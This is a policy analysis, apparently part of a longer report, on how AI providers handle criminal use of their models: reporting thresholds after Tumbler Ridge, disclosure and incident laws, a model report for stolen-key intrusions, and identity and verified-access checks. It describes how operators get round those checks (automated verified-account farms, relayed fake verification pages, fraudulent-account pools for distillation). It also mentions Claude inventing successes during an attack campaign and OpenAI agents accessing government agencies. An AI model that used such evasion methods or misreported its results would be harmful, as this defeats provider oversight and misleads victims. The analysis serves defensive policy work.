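Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 gives the company more freedom to volunteer information. According to the blog post *Anthropic’s new privacy policy*, the company may share conversations if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for one of four purposes, including preventing serious harm to property and addressing illegal activity. Those two purposes would cover most intrusions. But the policy applies to consumer accounts. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification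 Language for Claude Users*, it excludes the developer platform and services under commercial agreements. It therefore doesn't cover many agents, including those running on stolen API keys.

### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for telling the police

The best-known decision not to report a user concerned a ChatGPT account whose conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025. About a dozen employees reviewed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), and some recommended telling the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the case didn't meet their threshold. OpenAI banned the account and told no one outside the company.

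On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. After the police released the killer's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers 16 days after the attack to explain that OpenAI had not reported the account because reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". He said the company would have reported it under newer criteria, which no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police.

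O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have begun relaxing its rule before the attack. If so, it apparently didn't apply the new rule to accounts it had already banned. A provider that lowers its threshold should search its old cases again, because a ban doesn't stop someone from carrying out a plan.

The case shows that better detection wouldn't necessarily have helped, since OpenAI had found the account and its staff had read the conversations. It is much weaker evidence of where the reporting threshold should be, because OpenAI hasn't published how many similar accounts it reviewed whose owners harmed nobody. If there were 999, reporting every similar account would have exposed those 999 people to police attention in order to identify one killer. Many people would accept that to save eight lives, but far fewer would accept it to prevent the theft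 of a database. Nobody knows whether the police would have acted on a report or could have prevented the attack.

### What has followed in Canadian law

Canada had no law that required OpenAI to report the account, and still had none by early December 2026. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June, would require a chatbot service to interrupt a user who expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. The government also wants these services to be open about their thresholds for reporting such situations (Government of Canada, 2026).

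DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) points out that the transparency duty covers statistics and policies, such as a reporting threshold, but doesn't oblige a company to report an incident. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the national police, the RCMP, about content suggesting that someone will kill or seriously harm another person, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Companies that break the law's binding duties could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

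The choice of a social media law to regulate chatbots has been controversial. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) opposed applying an earlier version of the act to chatbots, after reports that a minister might press companies to report more from private chats. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* argued for covering consumer chatbots immediately, citing OpenAI's silence about the Tumbler Ridge account.

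Political pressure grew in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the killer. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). As of 5 December, C-34 was still in committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected work on amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). DLA Piper thinks the bill's provisions could take years to come into force.

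Even then, the law probably wouldn't cover most criminal agents. AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* describes the chatbots the law covers as publicly accessible systems that hold human-like conversations. An agent that sends commands through an API on a business account doesn't fit that description well.

### Why a rule about violence fits computer crime badly

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles potential violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the more serious cases get a deeper investigation. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

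These reviewers have to predict what a person will do from what the person has written. In an intrusion, the damage may already have happened, and the open question is usually whether the target agreed to a security test. Calling the target can often help answer that question, which is outside a psychologist's expertise.

The word "imminent" is also a poor guide to when to report. A thief who copies medical records may cause no physical danger, so a rule about violence would not require the provider to report the theft. An attack on a hospital's systems could endanger patients, but the conversation may contain only server addresses and passwords. If the operator is using a stolen key, a referral like those OpenAI makes for violence would first name the key's owner, who is a victim.

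### What American law lets a provider disclose

The main US restriction is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It limits what companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public may reveal about their customers. Email is the standard example of a communication service. Remote computing means storing or processing data for customers.

How far the Act covers AI models is unsettled. A chatbot differs from email because a prompt goes to the provider's own system, not to another person. An API that processes a company's documents looks more like a remote computing service. But the Act protects the contents held by such a service only if the provider isn't authorised to access them for any purpose beyond storage and processing. A contract that lets the provider use prompts to improve its products could therefore put those prompts outside the Act. A cautious provider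 would assume that the Act applies and that it therefore needs a ground for disclosure.

| Ground for disclosure | What the provider may give, and to whom | How well it fits an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury | Contents and account records, to a government body | Possibly an attack on a hospital, but not ordinary data theft |
| Contents obtained inadvertently that appear to concern a crime | Contents, to the police | Doubtful if the provider was searching for crime |
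| Protecting the provider's own rights or property | Contents and records, to anyone | Good for theft of the provider's service, weaker for harm to others |
| The customer's consent | Contents and records, to anyone | Good when the customer is the victim of key theft |
| No special ground | Records without contents, to anyone except a government body | Network addresses and times, for the attacked organisation or another provider |

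The Act therefore makes it easier to send a list of network addresses to a private company than to the police. It also makes stolen-key cases easier to report than cases in which the operator owns the account. The key owner is the provider's customer, and under the rules for remote computing, a customer can consent to the disclosure of contents. When a provider asks the owner whether the activity is theirs, it can ask in the same message for permission to give the records to investigators. An operator who owns the account is unlikely to agree, although the provider may argue that its terms of service already contain consent.

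If no legal ground for disclosure applies, the provider can tell the police in general terms that it may hold relevant records, but even this needs legal advice. Investigators can then seek a warrant. As Anthropic explains, a US agency can first ask a provider to preserve the data for 90 days, which doesn't require disclosing it. Preservation helps only if the provider still has the conversation.

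### Incident laws and a customer's crime

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to address dangerous models, so an intrusion by a customer is usually either not covered or a borderline case.

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Would a customer's intrusion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
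| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only in a catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours | Probably only in a catastrophe |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Possibly, if the harm is serious enough |
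| EU Digital Services Act | Suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, to the police or courts | Promptly | Only if there is such a threat and the service counts as hosting |

California's SB 53 has the most precise test. Harm from misuse becomes reportable when it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The GTG-1002 campaign would very probably not have met this test, because humans approved each new stage and nobody has reported deaths or damage on that scale. A provider could therefore discover a state-sponsored break-in at several companies and not be required to report it under SB 53.

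The EU AI Act is broader, covering incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or certain violations of fundamental rights. A criminal's use of a model could meet that definition. But the report goes to a regulator of AI models, which has no particular ability to help victims, such as a retailer that needs to change its passwords. The code of practice also gives providers up to 15 days to report serious damage to property.

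Whether the Digital Services Act applies to a conversation with an agent depends on what the service does. The Act's duty to report threats to life falls on hosting services, which store information at a user's request. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) both accept that the Act covers some of their companies' services, and Anthropic's refers to a search provider whose results it filters. Neither report settles whether an API that answers requests and then deletes them counts as hosting. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so a hosting company must report the threats it learns of but doesn't have to search for them.

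### The nearest working duty: child abuse material

American platforms do have to report one kind of crime. When they learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services, federal law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. OpenAI explains that a report may include the material and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to police forces. The law doesn't require platforms to search for the material, partly because compelled searches could raise constitutional problems. Anthropic also commits to making such reports in its usage policy, according to ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities*.

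NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The fall is partly due to a new way of combining reports about the same widely shared material. OpenAI sent NCMEC about 700 reports a day in the first half of 2026. In the following quarter, it made little more than two referrals a day about violence. OpenAI's two counts aren't strictly comparable, because it may send NCMEC several reports about the same user or file and counts later additions as new reports.

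Many of the reports don't give the police enough information to investigate. NCMEC separates reports with enough detail for an investigation from those it calls informational, which may lack details about the user or concern viral images that others have already reported many times. A little under half of the reports in 2022 had enough detail for an investigation. In 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that police struggled to decide which reports to pursue. Two reports could look equally serious, yet only one might lead to someone who was abusing a child. The researchers attributed this partly to platforms leaving important fields empty, sometimes because their engineers had little time to improve the reports.

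A company can follow a reporting law without helping any child. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, and that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material while checking training data. Amazon didn't say where the material had come from, so NCMEC couldn't turn the reports into leads for the police.

Reports of intrusions would be harder to write well than reports of abuse images. An abuse image is illegal in itself, and a platform can recognise a known one automatically by comparing file fingerprints, but a network scan has no such fingerprint. A reporting system for intrusions would do best to copy the single recipient, which can combine reports from many companies and send each to the right police force, without copying a form that a provider can submit almost empty. A useful form would also state which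 parts of a conversation someone at the company had read, because American police may need a warrant to open material that nobody there has viewed.

### Sharing with other providers

An operator banned by one provider can move to another within minutes, so companies have a reason to warn one another. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) names the Frontier Model Forum and the Tech Coalition among the company's industry partners. Members of the Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. The Tech Coalition works on child safety and runs Lantern, through which platforms exchange signals about accounts that break their child-safety rules.

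In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of an attack with one another and with the government, even where other laws might forbid it. The Act limits their liability for sharing and requires them to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. But it lapsed in October 2025, and Congress then revived it only with temporary extensions. A provider that relies on the Act has to check that it is in force before sharing anything.

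The Act suits the sharing of network addresses, malware fingerprints and the contact address in a ransom note, but it is a poor fit for lists of suspicious customers. Providers shouldn't exchange such lists, because a lawful tester whom one company wrongly banned could lose access to every major model at once, with no single company responsible for the mistake. Sharing technical traces is safer if each recipient treats a match as a reason to investigate and then makes its own decision, since an address may have passed to a new user or belong to a shared gateway.

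### A report for a stolen-key intrusion

Suppose someone steals an API key from a bookkeeping firm and uses it to run an agent that breaks into an online retailer. The provider could keep one record of the case and send each recipient only the parts that recipient needs. The entries in the table are invented.

| Part of the record | Example | Key owner | Attacked organisation | Cyber agency | Police | Other providers |
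|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times and current status | First seen at 02:10; still active | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the key owner | The bookkeeping firm, an apparent victim | – | No | No | Yes | No |
| Name of the attacked organisation | The retailer | No | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systems and logins affected | Order database; two administrator accounts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
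| Data taken and backdoors left | About 40,000 customer records; a hidden script on the web server | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network addresses and client software | Two addresses; one program name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ransom contacts and malware fingerprints | One email address; two files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation | Prompts, replies and tool results in order | No | Short extracts needed for repairs | No | Yes | No |

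The attacked organisation needs practical details most. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who used stolen keys against European political groups, hid a backdoor among a website's font files and tampered with the victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the attacker back in. A victim told only that there had been a break-in could have restored those backups. The provider should name the accounts whose passwords were stolen but leave out the passwords, because sending them by email would be dangerous.

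Each statement in the provider's message to the retailer should have its source beside it: the provider's own logs, a reply from the retailer's server, or a claim by the model. Claude sometimes invented successes during the 2025 campaign, and a false claim of data theft could cause the retailer real trouble. Under EU data-protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator after becoming aware of a personal data breach, and the provider's message could start that period.

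*The first hour.* As soon as an investigator has good evidence that the key is stolen and can identify the target, the provider should block the suspicious sessions and contact both companies. One ShinyHunters affiliate took roughly three hours to get from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A warning on the second day would have been too late for the first victim but could still have helped some of the organisations in the second case.

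The provider can also use the two messages to find out what its records can't show. It asks the bookkeeping firm whether the firm itself was responsible for the use, and asks the retailer whether it authorised a test from these addresses. If both say no, the provider has much stronger grounds for a police report than any detector could give it. If the retailer did hire a tester, the provider can withdraw the warning about an intrusion, but it still has to deal with the stolen key.

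The retailer may be hard to reach. A message from an unknown company about an AI break-in looks like a scam, and an intruder may be reading the retailer's email. The provider should call the retailer or use a published security contact, and give the retailer a way to verify the warning through the national cyber agency. If the target is a software supplier, the agency can also help warn the supplier's customers. One supplier breach in Anthropic's 2026 report exposed data from about 200 customers.

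The provider should send the cyber agency a short report within 24 hours, even if the investigation is incomplete. EU cybersecurity law sets a similar timetable for important companies that suffer serious incidents themselves, with an early warning due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The provider can also share the technical traces with other providers on the first day, once an investigator has removed addresses that belong to victims or to ordinary shared services.

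The police report can usually follow within 72 hours, or immediately if someone's life is in danger. It should first say that the account holder appears to be a victim. It should include the model's replies as well as the prompts, which would avoid the Brazilian lawyer's objection. It should also state the legal ground for disclosing them. Without consent or another legal ground, the provider would send only what the law allows and preserve the rest. If a contract prevented the provider from storing the conversation, the report would consist mainly of times, addresses and amounts of use.

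OpenAI's conduct in Australia shows what can happen without reporting deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the models accessed the agencies in June and that OpenAI apologised and named the agencies in September. Information Age reported in November that the government hadn't learned of one of these breaches, at a Medicare data portal, until September. The agents were OpenAI's own, so the company didn't have to consider a customer's privacy or guess who was responsible.

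The number of reports should be manageable. In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, about five new intrusions began each day, and the two-stage system found 81 percent of them. If staff confirm each case before reporting it, that comes to about 1,500 reports a year. A single agency could read them all and tell the provider whether each one was accurate, new and useful. Banks rarely get that feedback, and OpenAI's count of 200 referrals doesn't include it either.

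## What identity checks on customers can and cannot do

When a key is stolen, even a perfect identity check identifies only the key's owner. If the bookkeeping firm had shown its registration papers and its owner's passport when it opened its account, the thief could still have used its key, and the provider would have linked the attack on the retailer to the firm's verified name. The hacktivist GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month, and checking every key owner's passport would not have made that campaign any harder.

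Checks can still help in such cases, and they help more when operators open accounts of their own.

### What a provider gains from a check

A registered business address or a telephone number confirmed at sign-up gives the provider a way to reach the account's owner that a thief can't easily change. This helps only if the provider uses it. The developer that gave METR free credits knew METR well, but METR mentions no warning from it during three weeks of theft.

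When a customer describes its work, the provider can also compare that description with how the customer uses the model. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* tells businesses to provide accurate information about their activities or how they intend to use OpenAI. If a firm that registered as a bookkeeper starts testing a retailer's login page, the provider can spot the mismatch before it knows how the firm normally uses the model.

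Checks also make throwaway accounts more expensive. If an account costs *c* to obtain and lasts *d* days before the provider bans it, an operator who keeps *n* accounts running pays

*n* × *c* / *d* per day.

As an invented example, suppose that accounts last ten days on average and that a document check raises the cost of each from $1 to $50, because the operator now needs a borrowed or forged identity. A network of 20,000 accounts would then cost $100,000 a day instead of $2,000, which could ruin a business that resells cheap access. An intruder who needs two accounts would pay $10 a day instead of 20 cents, which would hardly matter to a criminal like GTG-50020, who demanded at least $1.5 million for one victim's data. Identity checks are therefore much better suited to stopping bulk abuse than to stopping a single intrusion.

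Operators who pass a check under their own names leave evidence for the police. But providers can sometimes identify people without one. Anthropic established that two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates at a university in Hunan and that one was interviewing for an offensive security job. A name is also less useful if the operator lives in a country that won't help with the investigation.

### Payment, document and business checks

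The lightest checks confirm a payment card, a phone number or both. *KYC in the LLM Era*, by Didit, a company that sells identity checks, describes payment details as the usual stand-in for identity when a customer buys API access, along with some mix of phone, location and email checks. As further screening, Microsoft requires a registration form only for certain restricted models, or when a customer wants to change the content filters or abuse monitoring. A card check is quick and excludes few businesses, but it accepts a stolen card until the real holder complains.

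Document checks are more demanding. Anthropic began asking some consumers for a government identity document and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A contractor called Persona carries out the checks, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, and customers may face one when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. They need the physical document and a phone with a camera. Photocopies, student cards and digital driving licences are not accepted. Customers who fail can try again and then contact Anthropic.

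For an organisation, Anthropic also asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number. OpenAI may compare similar details with official business or tax records. In 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation checks for access to some of its newest models. One identity document could then verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Singh. OpenAI now says an individual can verify only one account or organisation.

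This limit stops one person from verifying a hundred accounts, but it can also stop an honest customer from verifying a second. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a developer who had already verified a personal account could not verify an older business account, where they needed the latest models. The suggested fix in the reply was to use another document or wait 90 days. OpenAI says its staff can't override a result or explain it in detail.

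Customers who fail OpenAI's organisation check keep the access they already have. This is fair to lawful customers, but a criminal operator who is satisfied with the models already available loses nothing by failing.

### Verified access for security professionals

Penetration testers need model capabilities that providers block for most customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each relax some of these blocks for vetted customers.

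Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for testing systems whose failure could be disastrous, such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government review every application for it together. Even the highest tier doesn't permit extortion, mass destruction of data or attacks that knock a service offline.

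OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. The Blue tier reduces some general models' refusals during defensive work, but the newest ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards. The Red tier reduces refusals on the newest models too and adds models specialised for security work. Customers need separate approval to use the most advanced of these specialised models, GPT-6 Cyber.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives selected organisations a security version of Gemini and an agent that finds and repairs software flaws. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria when it announced a restricted security model in July.

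| Scheme | What applicants show | What they get | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Identity or business documents; a description of their work | Fewer blocks on defensive work | Users of the free plan |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | The same, plus proof of professional testing and stricter security | Fewer blocks on authorised attacks, for up to 75 people | Individuals; many new or very small firms |
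| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems | Fewer blocks on the riskiest tests, for up to 25 people | Nearly everyone else |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Identity check; individuals also need a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on some general models | Individuals who are under 18 or have no eligible paid plan |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Stronger verification and separate approval | Specialised models; fewer refusals on the newest general models | Individuals, apart from a few exceptions |
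| Google, Fairwind | Background check on the organisation | Security models and a repair agent | Individuals; organisations that Google doesn't select |

The tiers for offensive work shut out many freelancers, who do much the same work as employees of large testing firms. A small company can enter Anthropic's Red Team tier with one recognised proof, such as a recent credit for discovering a catalogued software flaw. Without such proof, the company must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. A skilled person who started a one-person business last month could easily fail. A criminal could meet the age requirement by buying a dormant company.

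Other exclusions depend on the applicant's customers and country. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. These concerns are reasonable but have little to do with the applicant's honesty.

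Delays can also shut people out. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. A company that waits to apply until an intruder is in its network may get its answer after the emergency is over. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one in the meantime if they qualify for it.

Anthropic also asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. But that confirmation only describes the team's procedure, and a dishonest employee could still attack a company that had not approved a test.

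Verified accounts are also more attractive to steal, because they face fewer blocks. The schemes now put almost as much weight on how customers sign in as on who they are. Individuals in Daybreak must use a physical security key. In Anthropic's developer console, the two upper tiers work only with API keys switched off. The same rule will apply to Defense Access from 15 December 2026, and until then its API keys must expire within seven days. Anthropic's programme also requires data retention by default, so that staff can look for misuse after approving a customer.

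### How operators get past identity checks

The group GTG-50020 built an automated system that opened accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces, passed their tests for bots, completed their identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later use. With software doing the work, these checks may take an operator almost no time, even if they take an honest customer five minutes.

The group also intercepted genuine identity checks. It led people to fake verification pages that relayed everything to the real service. When the victims proved who they were, the group captured their documents and the sessions the service had just approved. The service had correctly verified a real person but then admitted someone else, much as a provider does when it accepts a stolen key.

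Anthropic doesn't report that the group used either method against an AI provider. But criminals have good reason to try, and Anthropic has seen several groups seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. GTG-50020 itself tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

The best figures on fraudulent accounts at an AI provider come from a different kind of abuse, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

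The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. The JADEPUFFER agent sent a little over 600 payloads during its ransomware attack. If each payload took one exchange, an average account in these campaigns could have sent them all. A provider that made fraudulent accounts a hundred times rarer would cripple a distillation campaign of this size, but an intruder would still find the one account needed for an attack like JADEPUFFER's.

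Anthropic responded by tightening verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Those schemes probably attract fraud because they offer something extra to people who are hard to vet. The tighter checks again burden security researchers, among others.

The problem continued after February. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to the Chinese company Alibaba. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Email addresses, payment cards and bans were therefore not enough to stop a determined buyer. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the accounts in either report had passed a document check, so we can't tell from these figures how often such checks fail.

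### The American proposal for cloud companies

In January 2021, the president ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The Commerce Department (2024) published its proposal three years later. It covers "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing resources such as processors and storage.

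Cloud companies would need a written programme for identifying foreign customers. According to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* by VOVE ID, another seller of identity checks, the programme would record each customer's name, address, means of payment, email, telephone number and network addresses. Companies would also have to find out who owns or controls a business customer, and certify their programmes to the Commerce Department every year. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* adds that American companies would be responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance.

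The proposal also includes a reporting duty, but it covers model training rather than intrusions. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a cloud company would have to report a foreign customer's transaction if it knew the transaction could result in training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability, so a company could not avoid the duty by deliberately not checking.

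The proposal has not become law, as far as public records show. The policy database AGORA lists it as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, and VOVE ID wrote that it was still not final in May 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the training reports, so that part of the proposal has a weaker legal basis than the identity checks.

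It probably wouldn't cover ordinary access to a model either. The definition Akin quotes covers services on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". Someone who sends prompts to Claude uses software that Anthropic chose, and the harness runs on another machine. VOVE ID argues that model APIs are covered if foreign customers get substantial computing power through them, but it would gain business from that reading. A code-execution sandbox is a harder case, because customers can run their own code in it.

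The rule might be more useful for the servers that operators rent to run their harnesses, but it would still apply only to foreign customers. Someone using cloud credentials stolen from an American company would look like a domestic customer.

Most academic proposals for KYC on computing power were written for purposes other than catching criminal agents. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and report them to the government. A threshold that high would exempt nearly all customers, including nearly all intruders, because running an agent for a few days takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train the model.

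A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has the same limitation. The rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip export restrictions by using data centres in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres therefore have to know who owns their customers, but a criminal who spends a few hundred dollars on model access is unlikely to use a "significant" amount of computing power.

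The US government tried a much blunter restriction on model access in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company restored Fable around the end of the month, after the government relaxed the order.

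A company that has collected email addresses and payment cards can't sort its customers by nationality within hours. Anthropic didn't say that it was unable to check nationality, however, and the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they now need controls for checking customers' nationality. A law that depends on a fact about customers should give providers time to establish it, or lawful customers will lose the service too.

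### Asking for an anonymous company

International standards say firms that set up companies for clients should establish who really owns each company, since criminals use anonymous shell companies to hide money. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether these firms actually do so, and published the results in *Global Shell Games* (2012) and a later book of the same name.

The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries, varying certain details in otherwise similar messages. Some emails appeared to come from a low-risk country, while others suggested corruption or links to terrorism. Some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money for confidentiality. Because the researchers randomly assigned the versions to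 firms, differences in the replies probably reflect these details rather than the kind of firm.

Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering more money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. When there were signs of a link to terrorism, fewer firms replied and fewer offered an anonymous company. Signs of corruption also reduced replies, but the firms that did answer were no stricter.

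Firms in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. One likely reason is that havens had come under international pressure to license and inspect these firms, while American states mostly left them alone. If so, supervision improved compliance more than knowing the rules did. The researchers didn't buy the companies, so some firms might still have asked for documents before completing a sale.

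A criminal needs only one careless firm. If 48 percent of replies are careless and the replies are independent, the chance of finding at least one among five is

1 − 0.52⁵ ≈ 96%.

The same calculation would apply to an operator who shops around among resellers of model access. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company with no obvious link to it, apparently to collect customers' conversations for training. A provider that accepted the reseller's registration papers would have learned the name of a real company but not that MiniMax was behind it.

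### Three ways to design the duty

A duty to verify identity could apply to every customer, to customers who show signs of risk or want access to stronger abilities, or to resellers. The table applies each design to the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts. The calculations use a price of 33 cents per check, which Didit advertises, and three invented figures: 2 percent of lawful customers fail the check, 1 percent of customers apply for stronger abilities, and each application takes an hour to review.

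| Design | Cost in the example | If the key is stolen | If the operator opens an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for everyone | $330,000 in fees; about 20,000 lawful customers fail | Names the victim | Makes bulk accounts expensive, single ones slightly dearer |
| Checks triggered by risk | About $345 a day for 1,045 alerts | Can alert the owner | Removes operators who can't or won't pass |
| Checks triggered by capability | $3,300 in fees; 10,000 hours of review | Little effect without secure sign-in | Keeps most operators away from the strongest abilities |
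| Duties on resellers | Mostly paid by resellers and their customers | No effect on resellers that run on stolen keys | Can separate one user from thousands behind an account |

*Checks for everyone* cost less in fees than one might expect. Their main drawback is that they exclude lawful customers, such as people without an accepted document or a suitable phone. The provider gets a name for every account, but 999,950 of the million names in the example belong to people who are not running an intrusion. The other 50 names may be stolen or borrowed.

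*Checks triggered by risk* burden far fewer people. Anthropic already uses them when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to verify. These checks can't be better than the detector that triggers them. Some law-abiding people will also refuse to send a selfie to an AI company, so refusal doesn't prove a crime.

If someone is misusing a stolen key and the provider asks the account's owner for a passport, the honest owner will supply it, the provider will mark the account as safe, and the thief will carry on. The request should therefore describe the suspicious activity and ask whether the owner recognises it, which also warns the owner that the key may have been stolen. The provider should treat a passed check as confirming only the owner's identity and still investigate the activity.

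*Checks triggered by capability* put the burden on customers who want capabilities that could do unusual harm. Their weakness is that many intrusions don't need the strongest abilities. In all of Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases, the operators used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That could mean stronger protection works, particularly as one Chinese company gave up on extracting Fable's security skills and turned to models with weaker safeguards. But Fable was open to ordinary customers, so any protection came more from its classifiers than from identity checks. It had also been available for only a few months.

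*Duties on resellers* address the accounts from which a provider learns the least. A law could require lawful gateways to attach the end-user identifiers that OpenAI now only recommends. A gateway could keep users' names rather than send them to the provider, and disclose them when the law required it.

The verified-access schemes already restrict resale more tightly than ordinary accounts do. OpenAI and Google forbid customers from passing on their special access. Anthropic gives separate approval to security firms that use Claude on a client's behalf, provided the client receives only finished work and never prompts the model. It also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model, but it doesn't yet accept products that let users write their own prompts. These limits keep the number of unknown users small, but they also keep useful security products off the market.

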